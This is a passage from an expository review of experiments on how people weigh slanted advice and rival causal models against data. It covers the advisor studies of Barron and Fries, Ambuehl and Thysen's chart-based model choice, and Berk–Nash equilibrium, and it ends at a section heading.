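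When the index of the rival program's account rose from 0 to 1, the index of the human advisor's account rose by about 0.29. Barron and Fries also report that up-advisors and down-advisors slanted their claims about five points less, although this estimate is less certain. Competition therefore restrained advisors somewhat, but far less than predicted by the strict fit rule, under which an advisor must fully match any improvement in a rival's fit or lose the investor.

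Advisors may also have worried about fitting the record too well. Those who knew only the record often claimed success rates that exactly matched the results before and after their chosen date. Those who also knew the truth rarely did, even when they lied. An exact match could look suspicious coming from someone who knew the true rates, since random results seldom match them exactly. But these advisors may instead have started from the true rates and adjusted them a little, without trying to hide anything.

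### Attempts to protect investors

Barron and Fries tested three ways to protect investors. They told investors what type of advisor they had (Disclosure), asked them to interpret the record for themselves first (InvestorPrior), or hid the record from advisors so they couldn't tailor their accounts to it (PrivateData). None of these brought the average investor significantly closer to the truth.

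The following table compares each treatment with Asymmetric, using only investors who met an up-advisor or a down-advisor. In Asymmetric, these investors missed the true rate by 15.3 points on average. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors:

| Protection | Change in the average error, in points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | −0.7 | −2.7 to +1.2 |
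| InvestorPrior | +0.5 | −1.4 to +2.3 |
| PrivateData | −0.1 | −1.6 to +1.3 |

Full protection would have reduced the error by about 5.1 points, the difference between these advisors and aligned ones. The results rule out full protection for all three measures, but not partial protection. Disclosure could have removed about half of the harm, and each of the other two measures up to about a third.

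Disclosure did lead investors to take the advisors' incentives into account, since the gap between those who met up-advisors and those who met down-advisors became much smaller. But about 30% of the accounts from these advisors were true, and investors couldn't tell which. With disclosure, they were about 1.6 points closer to the truth when the advisor had lied and about 2.4 points further from it when the advisor had been honest. The second effect could be due to chance, and Barron and Fries had not planned this comparison. Still, general distrust would plausibly help less when advisors know the truth and sometimes tell it.

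Asking investors to interpret the record first may have failed because they had no particular reason to defend their first answers. In another experiment, which Fries describes as work in progress with Barron, people could take a stake in a company's success or failure after interpreting its record. They were sceptical of accounts that contradicted their earlier choices, but were more open to changing their minds when the new account fitted the data very well.

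### Why advice without private information matters

Economists usually model unverifiable advice as "cheap talk", in which sending a message costs nothing and the listener considers what the speaker knows and wants. Barron and Fries worked out what this theory predicts for their experiment when aligned advisors are honest.

If advisors know the truth, investors should believe moderate claims, because only honest advisors make them. A very high claim might come from an honest advisor or an up-advisor, so investors should respond to all very high claims with the same fairly high estimate, and likewise to all very low claims with the same fairly low estimate. Some persuasion in the Asymmetric treatment is therefore consistent with the theory.

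If advisors know only the record, their messages give investors no new information, so the theory predicts no persuasion. With the illustrative record, an investor should answer 55% whatever the advisor claims. The 9.6-point gap in the Symmetric treatment contradicts this prediction.

The theory also implies that the date and the earlier rate shouldn't affect how investors respond to a given claim about the current rate. If investors trusted well-fitting explanations more, dishonest advisors would use them more often, until these explanations no longer deserved extra trust. Barron and Fries show that this remains true even if investors somewhat tend to take well-fitting messages literally. The Competition results contradict this prediction as well, since investors responded to the explanation when the program's claim stayed the same.

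### What if the record is just hard to read?

These predictions assume that investors can work out the Bayesian answer. Hardly anyone could do this in their head, because it means comparing seven dates and, for each one, averaging over every possible pair of success rates. If people find the record hard to read, an advisor with no extra facts can still provide a useful second opinion. Barron and Fries acknowledge this at the end of their discussion of cheap talk, where they note that people may draw different conclusions from the same data, so an investor could learn from the advisor's reading of it.

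A rough calculation shows how much weight an advisor's claim might deserve. Suppose that investors and advisors make independent errors in reading the record, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that advisors slant their claims by the average amounts from the Symmetric treatment, and are equally likely to add 12.5 points, subtract 7 points or add nothing. An investor who knows this general pattern but not the advisor's type should give the claim a weight of about 44%, which is close to the half that investors seem to have given it. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, the best weight is about 22%, and investors trusted their advisors far too much.

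We therefore need to know how badly people read such records before we can call the persuasion irrational. We also need to know what investors would have done without advice, but the main comparison is between types of advisor. Up-advisors and down-advisors left investors further from the truth than aligned advisors did. This doesn't show that investors would have done better to ignore all advice.

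The difficulty of the task could also help explain why investors distrust bad explanations, since a poor fit may show that the advisor read the record carelessly. Barron and Fries suggest another possibility: some liars may be skilled enough to adjust the whole account, while others change only the claim that matters to them. A poor explanation would then be a sign of a clumsy lie, so it would be sensible to distrust it. This would fit the finding that bad explanations reduce trust more than good ones increase it.

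So the experiment rules out the possibility that people both read perfectly and reason fully strategically, but it doesn't rule out every strategic theory of persuasion. It also shows that how well an explanation fits the data affects whether people choose it. It doesn't establish whether people check fit because they believe the best-fitting explanation must be true or because they learn something about the advisor from it.

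In *Narrative Persuasion 3*, Barron and Fries (2025) registered a follow-up that could help separate these explanations. They planned to recruit 720 people for four versions of the Symmetric treatment. The first repeats the original. The second asks investors for their own estimates first, which would show how well they read the record unaided. The third tells investors their advisor's type, and the fourth also warns them that advisors have no additional information and may slant their messages.

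In these versions, investors lose no inside information by distrusting their advisors. If they treat the advice as a second opinion, they should correct for the slant once they know its direction, and most of the gap between investors who meet up-advisors and those who meet down-advisors should disappear. If a large gap remained after the warning, the difficulty of the task would be a much less convincing explanation. Barron and Fries calculated that they would have an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point fall in persuasion from its original average of 4.8, so they could easily miss a protection that removed less than half of the persuasion. The registry entry lists no results, and in May 2026 Fries still listed the main paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review*.

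## Choosing between two models when the data can be checked

Charles and Kendall's subjects gave weight to false interpretations even though they had a table that refuted those interpretations. Ambuehl and Thysen found much better judgment in a laboratory experiment in Zurich. They stated two rival causal models, offered charts that subjects could use to tell the models apart, and made each subject follow one model or the other. Most subjects found the evidence they needed.

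### The task

The experiment took place in June and July 2025 with 414 people from a university subject pool. In each round, subjects decided how much to invest. The investment could affect a bonus, and the payoff was the bonus minus the investment. Subjects did not know the mechanism, which also involved two coloured counters. Each counter could be a cause, an intermediate step or a symptom of something else.

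Two advisors each described a causal model in a video, in writing and in a diagram. The researchers fitted both models to data from the true mechanism. Using the fitted model, each advisor recommended an investment and predicted two payoffs, one for following their own recommendation and one for following the rival's. Subjects knew that these numbers were accurate if the advisor's model was correct and meaningless otherwise. They then picked an advisor, and their investment was automatically set to the amount that advisor recommended.

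Before choosing, subjects could open any of 18 charts. Six each showed how two of the four variables were related, and the other 12 showed the same pairs with a third variable held fixed. The charts contained no sampling error. Nobody told subjects which charts to open or what a causal model implies about correlations.

One of the two advisors was right in 14 of the rounds, and both were wrong in another four. The instructions warned subjects that refuting one advisor therefore didn't prove the other right. Each subject received the payoff from one decision, picked at random from the whole study. In the high-stakes condition, one advisor usually predicted that following the advice would pay about 72 Swiss francs, and the other predicted about 48. All amounts were a third as large in the low-stakes condition.

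### One round

In one of the easier rounds, both advisors say that investing directly affects the bonus. They also agree that one counter is a separate cause of the bonus and the other is a symptom of both the investment and the bonus, but they disagree about which counter is which (amounts are in francs, for high stakes):

| | Correct advisor | Wrong advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cause of the bonus | First counter | Second counter |
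| Symptom of investment and bonus | Second counter | First counter |
| Recommended investment | 57 | 4 |
| Predicted payoff from following this advisor | 72 | 48 |
| Predicted payoff from following the rival | 42 | 18 |

The wrong advisor treats the second counter as a separate cause of the bonus, and so holds it fixed when estimating the investment's effect. But the counter is a result of the bonus, so holding it fixed hides most of that effect. With the parameters that Ambuehl and Thysen published, the wrong advisor's estimate is only 27% of the true effect, which leads the advisor to recommend a small investment.

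Either of two charts is enough to show that the wrong advisor is mistaken. This advisor says that investing affects the first counter, but the chart of those two variables shows no correlation. The advisor's model also implies that investment and the second counter are unrelated, but the chart of those two shows a strong correlation. The other four simple charts don't help subjects choose between the models, because both models imply a correlation in each. A subject who missed the evidence and followed the wrong advisor would earn 42 francs instead of 72.

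In two of the harder rounds, the advisors agree that only one counter directly affects the bonus, but disagree about which. Both models imply that every pair of variables is correlated, so the six simple charts can't show which model is right. The subject has to hold fixed the counter that the wrong advisor names and notice that the other counter is still correlated with the bonus.

### How choices reveal a rule

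A single choice says little about how someone made it. In the round above, the correct advisor also predicts the higher payoff, so a subject who picks that advisor may have checked the charts or may simply have liked the larger number. Ambuehl and Thysen therefore designed the rounds so that each rule would produce a different pattern of right and wrong choices. Four of their rounds, here called A to D, show how this works:

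| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use all the correlations | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Use only the six simple charts | Right | Right | Guess | Guess |
| Best-case rule | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Worst-case rule | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Pick the smallest investment | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |

Round A is described above. Round B has the same diagrams, but the correct advisor predicts 48 francs and the wrong one predicts 72. In the two harder rounds, C and D, the correct advisor recommends the smaller investment. That advisor makes the higher prediction in C and the lower one in D.

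The researchers could reverse the predictions with the same diagrams by changing how much people in the data had typically invested. Every fitted model correctly predicts the average bonus at the average investment. If past investments were small, an advisor who thinks that investing works well will expect a large gain from investing more. If they were large, an advisor who thinks that investing hardly works will expect to save most of the money by investing less and still keep most of the bonus.

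The researchers then estimated which mix of rules would best reproduce the choices, allowing for some random errors. They looked at how each person's choices were related, as well as how many choices were right. Suppose that half of all choices are right in A and half in B. If everyone is guessing, a quarter of people should be right in both. If half follow the best-case rule and half the worst-case rule, nobody should be right in both. The method estimates how common each rule is without labeling every individual. Estimates from seven rounds predicted choices in the other seven with about a tenth of the error that resulted from assuming everyone guessed.

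### Most people used the charts

Subjects chose the correct model in about 10 of the 14 rounds on average, compared with the 7 they would get right by guessing. The researchers classed 65.4% of subjects in the low-stakes condition and 56.9% in the high-stakes condition as using all the correlations. These subjects still seem to have chosen at random in roughly one round in five, and so picked the wrong model in about one in ten.

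With both conditions combined, another 24.1% of subjects used some kinds of correlation but not others. Many of them understood the simple charts but not those that held a third variable fixed. The remaining 17.5% did not use the data consistently.

Subjects who couldn't identify the correct model from the data mostly guessed or played safe. Of all subjects, 18.3% fell back on a cautious rule: 11.6% followed the worst-case rule and 6.8% picked the smallest investment. Only 3.8% followed the best-case rule, which Eliaz and Spiegler's theory assumes everyone follows. Another 17.5% guessed. (This group overlaps with the 17.5% who used no data, but the two aren't the same.)

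Tripling the stakes didn't help. The share of subjects who used all the correlations was 8.5 percentage points lower with high stakes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 22 points to a rise of 5, so a large improvement is unlikely. Ambuehl and Thysen conclude in their results that the remaining errors reflect limited ability rather than a lack of motivation. They write the reverse in one sentence of their introduction, but that doesn't fit the finding. In their survey, Ambuehl and colleagues cite experiments on other errors of judgment in which raising the stakes many times over led to slight improvements at most.

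The subjects' success is surprising because people usually do badly when experimenters ask them to update probabilities. They seem to have succeeded mainly because they didn't have to calculate anything. In principle, they could have estimated the best investment from the chart of investment against bonus, but they opened it in only 26% of cases and relied on it alone in 2%. They were more interested in how the investment related to each counter, which often distinguishes the models.

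Subjects were also selective. The median subject opened four of the 18 charts. On average, subjects opened 2.8 of the charts that hold a variable fixed, and the two models disagreed on about three quarters of these. Subjects seem to have worked out what each model implied and then looked for it in the charts. In about 40% of rounds, though, they opened no chart that could distinguish the models. If they were right half the time in those rounds, they must have been right about 86% of the time in the others.

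The subjects were better prepared than most people, since 64% studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. But only 54% could complete the phrase "Correlation does not…", and fewer than a quarter had taken a class on causal inference. People who knew more statistics, or who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, chose the correct model more often. Political views made no significant difference.

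### When both advisors were wrong

In the four rounds without a correct model, subjects spent an average of 68 seconds instead of 50 and opened slightly more charts, so they didn't reject one advisor and accept the other without checking.

Most subjects then seem to have picked the model that conflicted with fewer charts. In three of these four rounds, one model had fewer conflicts than the other, and between 57% and 69% of subjects chose it. In the fourth, both models had the same number of conflicts, and choices split almost evenly.

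Counting contradictions can lead to a bad decision, because a model can get many details right and still be badly wrong about which action is best. In one low-stakes round, the best investment was 78 francs. It would have been 8 francs if the model with fewer contradictions were true, and 36 francs if the other were. Yet 61% of subjects chose the model with fewer contradictions, and following it would have cost them about 28 francs more than following the other.

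Ambuehl and Thysen had not planned this analysis, and it covers only four rounds. It still suggests that when people can't calculate a likelihood, they judge fit by checking whether correlations are present or absent, without considering how improbable the whole dataset would be under the model.

### Choosing without any data

Most subjects used the charts, so their choices didn't show what they would do without them. In a second part of the experiment, the researchers removed the diagrams, the charts and the recommended investments. They told subjects that exactly one advisor was right and showed only the predicted payoffs. For half of the decisions, they listed the payoffs by advisor, as in the first part:

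| | Follow this advisor | Follow the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor A predicts | 72 | 42 |
| Advisor B predicts | 48 | 18 |

For the other half, they listed what the subject could earn from each choice. With the same payoffs, this gives:

| | If A is right | If B is right |
|---|---|---|
| Follow A | 72 | 18 |
| Follow B | 42 | 48 |

The second format makes the risk easy to see. A pays (72, 18) and B pays (48, 42), where the first number is the payoff if the chosen advisor is right and the second is the payoff if the rival is. Either choice averages 45 francs if the advisors are equally likely to be right, but B is much safer.

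In the first format, the 42 is A's prediction of what a follower of B will earn. Someone who follows A when B is right gets 18, which appears only in B's prediction. A cautious person who mistakes A's 72 and 42 for the two possible results of following A will choose A to be safe, because 72 is more than B's 48 and 42 is more than B's 18.

To test whether people were making this mistake, the researchers also used payoffs of (72, 42) for A and (48, 18) for B. Choosing A now has both the higher best payoff and the higher worst payoff. But when the payoffs are listed by advisor, advisor A predicts 72 and 18 while advisor B predicts 48 and 42, so someone who misreads them will think B is the safer choice. Choosing B pays 6 francs more than choosing A if advisor B is right, but 54 francs less if advisor A is right. It therefore makes sense only for someone who is at least 90% sure that advisor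 B is right, and subjects had no information that could justify such confidence.

| | Listed by advisor | Listed by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the best-case option, A, from (72, 18) and (48, 42) | 36% low stakes, 32% high | 10% low stakes, 6% high |
| Chose the inferior option, B, from (72, 42) and (48, 18) | 24% low stakes, 28% high | 4% low stakes, 2% high |

Most choices that looked hopeful were therefore probably mistakes. The researchers estimate that 63% of subjects were cautious throughout and didn't get confused, while another 21% wanted to be cautious but regularly misread the payoffs when they were listed by advisor. Subjects who did worse on the reasoning test chose the best-case option more often in that format, but the difference wasn't significant when the payoffs were listed by choice. Replacing the advisors with bets on the colour of a ball made little difference.

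The best-case rule may still help predict behaviour outside the laboratory because people get confused. Politicians and consultants tend to announce what will happen if we follow them or their rivals. Their listeners may then choose the model with the best predicted outcome even if they don't prefer to gamble, at least when they can't check the data.

The Zurich experiment is only a weak test of the best-case rule as Eliaz and Spiegler apply it to voters. Unlike a single vote, each subject's choice determined the outcome, and subjects had little time to enjoy a hopeful belief before learning the outcome.

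### An earlier version with a broader sample

Hopeful choices were more common in an earlier set of experiments. Ambuehl and Thysen (2024), in *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*, compared students with a sample of the general US population, who did a shorter and simpler version of the task:

| | Students | US general population |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently chose the correct model | Nearly 40% | 5% |
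| Used only the simple correlations | 15% | 20% |
| Used no correlations effectively | 45% | 75% |
| Followed the most hopeful model | 15% | Over 40% |
| Chose the smallest investment | 30% | 40% |

(The last two rows overlap with the others, because someone can combine a rule about data with a rule about payoffs.)

These experiments didn't tell subjects what they would earn by following one advisor if the other was right. That made the worst case hard to see, which the researchers later gave as a possible reason for the hopeful choices. It doesn't explain why so few people in the general sample used the data. One treatment raised the share who opened charts by 13 percentage points, but the share who consistently chose correctly stayed at 5%.

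The earlier experiments also measured whether students preferred simple or complex models. About 23% favoured models with more links and 10% favoured simpler ones. Leaving out an arrow rules out a possible effect, so adding one can only make a model compatible with more data. Someone who isn't sure that an effect is absent may therefore reasonably prefer the diagram that allows for it. A preference for more links can't explain why the chain appealed to Charles and Kendall's subjects, because their chain, their collider and the true model all have two arrows.

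### When people can mix two models

The Zurich subjects had to pick one advisor, so we can't tell from their choices whether they believed one model completely or only found it more likely. Aina and Schneider (2026), in *Weighting Competing Models*, let 300 Americans recruited online mix two models in a much simpler task.

A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it, and subjects estimated the probability that it was bag A. Each bag held six balls, but there were two possible accounts of their colours. Two "robots" each proposed how to fill the bags, and the computer secretly picked one of them to do it, with equal chances. In one task the proposals were:

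| | Purple balls in bag A | Purple balls in bag B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Robot 2 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Suppose the ball is purple. If Robot 1 filled the bags, the chance that the ball came from bag A is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If Robot 2 filled them, the chance is 5/(5 + 1), or 83%. Subjects saw both predictions, so they only had to decide how much weight to give each.

A purple ball has a probability of 6/12 under Robot 2's proposal and 4/12 under the other robot's. A Bayesian therefore gives Robot 2 a weight of 60% and answers 0.6 × 83% + 0.4 × 25% = 60%. Someone who follows the fit rule answers 83%, and someone who ignores fit and weights the robots equally answers 54%.

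Each subject did seven such tasks. Allowing for small deviations, their guesses matched these rules as follows:

| Rule | Share of guesses |
|---|---|
| Follow the better-fitting model | 33% |
| Weight both equally, whatever the fit | 18% |
| Follow the worse-fitting model | 12% |
| Bayesian weighting | 8% |

(The remaining guesses matched none of these rules.)

The guesses that followed the worse-fitting model look like mistakes in judging fit, because hardly anyone chose it consistently. The fit rule does better here than in the experiment with company records, probably because fit is easier to judge when it only means comparing how many purple balls each robot uses. The subjects also didn't have to worry that a robot was trying to mislead them.

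Following the fit rule can lead to beliefs that no single model could produce. If the ball is orange, Robot 1's model fits better and puts the chance of bag A at 5/(5 + 3), or 62.5%. So a subject who always follows the better-fitting robot thinks bag A is more likely than not whichever colour comes up. This is how the fund salesperson described earlier could persuade a client in advance. Aina and Schneider compared people's answers for both colours and found this inconsistency in half of the pairs, mostly in the direction the fit rule predicts. In a later study, it nearly disappeared when both robots' predictions pointed the same way, so carelessness alone can't explain it.

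In another treatment, the researchers added a third robot, whose prediction in one task was exactly the Bayesian answer. Across the tasks, subjects still followed the best-fitting robot nearly three times as often as the third one. Subjects couldn't have ruled out any of these robots by checking, whereas the charts in Zurich could show that a model was false.

### Why the Zurich subjects did better

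The Zurich experiment differs from Charles and Kendall's in many ways:

| | Charles and Kendall | Ambuehl and Thysen |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12 or 16 rows, always on the screen | 18 charts, which subjects had to open |
| Interpretations | True patterns that suggest a causal model | Causal models stated in words and diagrams |
| Choice | Any position on a slider | One of two advisors |
| Cost of a mistake | At most 17 cents in the main table | Usually about 10 or 30 francs |
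| Subjects | About 2,000 online and 103 in a laboratory | 414 in a laboratory |

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers recorded choices. Suppose a subject thinks the correct model is 60% likely and the wrong one 40%. With payoffs of (72, 18) and (48, 42), a subject who cares only about the average payoff should follow the advisor more likely to be right. This subject would pick the correct advisor every time and would seem to have rejected the wrong model. On the slider, a subject who put 60% on the accurate summary and 40% on the chain would choose 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.60, which looks like a compromise. Charles and Kendall point out that a forced choice rules out the weighting they observed.

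Nearly half of the guesses Aina and Schneider's subjects made with a slider followed just one robot, so a slider doesn't necessarily lead to compromise. But their task was too different from the one in Zurich to show what people there would have done with a slider, and neither team gave people the same data and varied only the format.

The type of subject clearly matters for the advisor task, because nearly 40% of students consistently chose correctly in the earlier experiments, compared with only 5% of the general sample. But it doesn't seem to explain Charles and Kendall's results, because their university students in London responded to the interpretations much as the online subjects did.

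People who can check the data don't always look at it. Ambuehl and Thysen also ran online pilots on Prolific, the platform that Charles and Kendall used, and more than 80% of subjects there didn't open a single chart. They seemed to be rushing, and higher stakes made no difference. In Zurich, subjects had to stay for at least 75 minutes, so they had little reason to hurry. Online subjects will do some work for a ready-made answer. Aina and Schneider's subjects had to press a key five times to see each robot's prediction, and they revealed both predictions in 84% of tasks. Fewer may be willing to look for evidence that they have to interpret themselves.

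Tripling the stakes didn't improve choices in Zurich, but even the low stakes there were far above those in the slider experiment. Each choice was less likely to count in Zurich, where subjects made about 40 decisions instead of nine, but this offsets only part of the difference. Nobody has tested whether Charles and Kendall's subjects would reject the chain if a mistake cost them 10 or 30 francs.

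People can see directly from a chart whether two variables are correlated. With rows of data, they have to sort and count the cases themselves, and to hold a third variable fixed, they have to do this within each group. This difference could explain much of the contrast, but neither experiment tested it by presenting the same data in both ways.

A stated model gives people more to test than a highlighted pattern does, because they can ask what else should be true if the model is right. The treatment in which Charles and Kendall asked about beliefs partly tests this. Subjects read a sentence spelling out the causal model before they chose a policy, but their choices didn't differ systematically from those in the other treatments. So stating the model in a sentence isn't enough to make people reject it, though adding diagrams and a clear warning that advisors' models may conflict with the data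 might be enough.

The Zurich advisors always proposed the same diagram with the counters swapped, so neither model was simpler or more natural. But in the slider experiment, the chain had an advantage because many subjects already leaned towards it. Subjects in Zurich might have found a wrong chain harder to give up if their choice had made no difference in the rival model.

A newer experiment may help explain the difference between choosing and weighting models. Ambuehl and Huang (2026) registered an online study, *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, with three binary variables, as in the slider experiment. They plan to ask people directly about causal relationships and test whether their answers fit a single causal model or a weighted mixture of several.

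## The models people form unaided, and whether feedback corrects them

Most of the subjects described so far heard an interpretation from somebody else. But people often look at data before hearing an explanation, and the first person to offer one has to find it without help. When subjects study data on their own, many find the main patterns, but others come up with causal stories that the data refute.

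### Advice that subjects wrote for each other

Charles and Kendall asked 201 Americans to study four of their tables, choose a policy for each and write advice for later subjects in their own words. Each writer could then bid up to $1 to have their advice shared. In each group of 20, the highest bidder's advice went to about 40 later subjects. That writer earned 2.5 cents for each reader who rated the advice helpful, which gave writers a reason to sound helpful but no reason to mislead anyone.

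In two of the tables, the choice made no difference to the outcome. The Strong table contained misleading correlations with the third variable, and the Null table contained none. The writers gave the following advice:

| Advice | Strong table | Null table |
|---|---|---|
| The choice makes no difference (correct) | 37% | 48% |
| Choose more BLUE, with a chain as the reason | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Choose more GREEN, with a collider as the reason | 2% | 0% |
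| Choose more BLUE, without either reason | 11.5% | 18% |
| Choose more GREEN, without either reason | 8.5% | 5% |
| Too vague to use | 25.5% | 27% |

(A few entries fit none of these categories.)

About half of the usable advice on the Strong table wrongly favoured one colour. About a third of the usable advice on the Null table did too, even though that table had no pattern to misread, so misleading correlations can't explain all of these errors. They do explain the chains, which almost disappeared when the correlations were absent. Most of the people who described a chain in the Null table had already seen the Strong table.

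Only four writers described the collider in the Strong table, while seven times as many described a chain. When Charles and Kendall asked 200 other people for real-world examples of each structure, those respondents rated chains as slightly easier to think of than colliders (4.62 against 4.96 on a scale where 7 is hardest), but this gap seems too small to explain the difference. They also found it as easy to think of examples in which one action has two separate effects as to think of chains, yet almost no writer read the Strong table that way. Charles and Kendall suggest that the two-effects story doesn't explain the correlation between the third variable and the outcome, while the chain does.

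The writers seem to have believed what they wrote. Those who described a chain in the Strong table chose BLUE more often themselves, felt more certain than those who gave correct advice, and bid slightly more to pass their advice on. They didn't seem careless either, since people who described a chain or a collider spent at least as long on the experiment as everyone else.

Another 401 people then read the winning advice. For the Strong table, those who read a chain or a bare recommendation to choose more BLUE chose BLUE more often than those who read correct advice, although not all the differences were statistically significant. Readers rated both chains and correct advice as more helpful than bare recommendations. With the Causal Strong table, in which BLUE halves the chance of a good outcome, chains still moved readers towards BLUE, but readers found them less helpful than correct advice.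 Only about ten pieces of advice won for each table, so the wording of a few could have affected these results.

### Which patterns people find

Fréchette, Vespa and Yuksel (2025), in *Extracting Models From Data Sets*, inferred people's models from their predictions rather than from their advice, which shows only what people decide to write down. They showed 230 students in San Diego the records of 11 imaginary machines, each with a red light, a blue light and a sound. Each record had 27 rows, and nobody told the students how the machines worked. The students took short notes, and later had only those notes to use when they predicted whether each machine would make a sound. They could win $25 if one randomly chosen prediction was correct.

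Their predictions were 71% accurate on average, compared with 50% for random guessing and 81% for the best possible rules. For the ten machines whose lights helped to predict the sound, students followed the best rule in 66% of cases when the relationships were strong and 57% when they were weaker. (A case is one student's predictions for one machine.)

Two of the structures show how a third variable can mislead people. In both, only the red light affects the sound directly, so anyone who can see the red light should ignore the blue one. In the first, the blue light is unrelated to everything else. In the second, the variables form a chain (blue → red → sound), so the blue light is correlated with the sound.

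| Structure | Strength of the relationships | Followed the best rule | Ignored the red light | Relied on the blue light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue unrelated | Strong | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Blue unrelated | Weaker | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| Chain | Strong | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| Chain | Weaker | 46% | 22% | 32% |

Students were more than twice as likely to rely on the blue light when it was correlated with the sound. This mistake lowered their accuracy by 9 percentage points in the chain with strong relationships, while ignoring the red light lowered it by 31.

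Following the best rule doesn't show that a student has found the right structure, because the best rule is the same in both. Fréchette and colleagues therefore hid the red light from some students in a few extra rounds. About a quarter of the group had followed the best rule for all four of these machines. In the chain, these students were 79 percentage points more likely to predict a sound when the blue light was on than when it was off. When the blue light was irrelevant, the difference was only 15 points and not statistically significant. So they had noticed how the blue light related to the sound and knew when to use it. They could still have been wrong about the direction of causation, because a red light that controlled both the blue light and the sound would produce the same correlations.

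Students in the experiment also disagreed without being offered rival interpretations. On average, two students who had seen the same record made opposite predictions 28% of the time, and pairs who often disagreed about one machine tended to disagree about others too. When students made the mistake of ignoring the relevant light while the relationships were strong, they ignored it again in 67% of cases when the relationships were weaker. Some disagreement about data therefore seems to come from lasting differences in how people read them.

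Kendall and Oprea (2024), in *On the complexity of forming mental models*, removed chance altogether. Their subjects saw a sequence of 12 inputs, each an *a* or a *b*, and after each input an output, *x* or *y*. A hidden rule determined every output. Subjects then predicted the next 12 outputs, and the researchers counted them as having found the rule if they got at least 11 right. In the main treatment, with 99 subjects, only one simple rule fitted each sequence. Subjects found it 41% of the time on average, but their success depended heavily on the rule:

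| Rule | Share who found it |
|---|---|
| The output alternates, whatever the input | 76% |
| The output repeats a three-step pattern, whatever the input | 73% |
| One input always gives *x* and the other always gives *y* | 64% |
| One input changes the output and the other leaves it the same | 22% |
| A three-step version of the previous rule | 5% |

A longer pattern was not much harder to find if it didn't depend on the inputs. The fourth rule is simple to state, but neither the latest input nor the latest output predicts the next output by itself, so people have to consider both together. Kendall and Oprea compared many measures of complexity, and the two that best predicted success measure how much information a person has to process to use a rule.

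Subjects described rules correctly only about 65% as often as they used them correctly. One person wrote "no idea, seems random" just after predicting the outputs successfully. Written advice may therefore understate how many people have a causal model. Some of Charles and Kendall's writers who simply recommended BLUE could have noticed the chain without being able to explain it.

In a second treatment, several rules fitted each sequence perfectly. Subjects who found one of them chose the rule that needed the least information more than two thirds of the time, compared with less than a third expected from random choice. Choosing by fit can't explain this preference, so people seem to choose partly by simplicity when several rules fit equally well.

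### How the task and the display affect success

People's success at finding causal structures varies widely between experiments. Ambuehl and colleagues describe one by Coenen and colleagues in which people picked the correct three-variable diagram from two options 87% of the time. In another, by Lagnado and Sloman, people chose from five options after watching a system 50 times and did no better than chance. Coenen's subjects could change the variables and see what happened, while Lagnado and Sloman's subjects only watched. The number of options also differed, but other studies confirm that people do better when they can intervene. They also do better when they can see which event came first, when there is little noise and when each effect has few causes.

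A common cause and a common effect (a collider) produce different correlations, so people can in principle tell them apart by watching. Steyvers and colleagues (2003) gave people observations and asked which of two structures more likely produced them. Ambuehl and colleagues cite this study as one in which performance varied greatly.

Even interventions can mislead people who look at one link at a time. In a causal chain, switching on the first variable often switches on both of the others. Fernbach and Sloman found that people frequently infer from this that the first variable also affects the last one directly, although its effect through the middle variable explains everything they saw.

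How people organise what they see also matters. Only about half of the students in San Diego tried to summarise the useful patterns in their notes. Others had the right information in front of them when they made their predictions but hadn't grouped it to reveal the patterns, and they did worse. In Zurich, the subjects who rejected wrong models had charts in which the information was already grouped this way.

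### How a wrong model can survive the data it helps produce

All of these subjects studied data that somebody else had produced. In everyday life, what we see often depends on what we do, and a wrong model can lead us to act in ways that hide its errors. Esponda and Pouzo described where such learning ends up in 2016, with a concept they called Berk–Nash equilibrium. It has two conditions:

- The person's actions are the best ones, given their beliefs.
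- The person believes only in those versions of their model that fit best, given the data that their actions produce.

Suppose that σ(a) is how often the person takes action a, Q(y | a) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | a) is its probability under the model with parameter value θ. The best-fitting θ is the one that minimizes

Σ σ(a) Σ Q(y | a) ln [Q(y | a) / Q_θ(y | a)],

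where the first sum runs over actions and the second over outcomes. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the person's own actions. An action that the person never takes has no weight, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still fit perfectly.

In a simple example, a stallholder sells jam and has no costs. At a price of p pounds, average daily sales are 24 − 2p jars, with normally distributed variation from day to day. The seller is certain that each extra pound on the price loses only one sale a day, so in the seller's model average daily sales are A − p, and only A is left to learn.

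The best price is really £6, which sells 12 jars and brings in £72 a day. Suppose the seller starts there. From sales of 12 at £6, the seller infers that A is 18. Under the seller's model, the best price is always half of A, so the seller raises the price to £9. Average sales fall to 6, which suggests that A is 15 and the best price is £7.50. At that price, the seller sells 9 jars, estimates A at 16.5 and moves to £8.25.

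If the seller keeps relying on the latest sales, these changes shrink and the price settles at £8. At this price, the seller sells 8 jars a day on average, as the model predicts if A is 16. The seller therefore keeps the price at half of A, which is £8, and earns £64 instead of £72 without seeing anything that conflicts with the model.

The model's error would show up if the seller had to alternate between £7 and £9. If sales are normally distributed, the best-fitting A minimises the average squared error, and it is again 16. The model then predicts 9 sales at £7 and 7 at £9, but the true averages are 10 and 6. No value of A can remove both errors. Berk–Nash equilibrium assumes that the seller would still never question the belief that raising the price by £1 loses one sale.

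Spiegler's personal equilibrium is a special case in which the wrong model is a causal diagram, such as the dieter's belief that a harmless symptom causes a disease. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Ambuehl and Huang that tested this theory. When the researchers changed the true process so that the theory predicted more frequent action, subjects acted more often, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. The theory was worse at predicting beliefs. Someone who thinks the supplement works by removing the symptom should think that, once we know whether a person has the symptom, knowing whether they took the supplement doesn't help predict the disease. Subjects' answers violated this condition, and they didn't fit a weighted mixture of causal diagrams either. So people's choices may move in the direction the theory predicts even when their beliefs don't form a consistent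 causal model.

### What 200 rounds of feedback can and cannot correct

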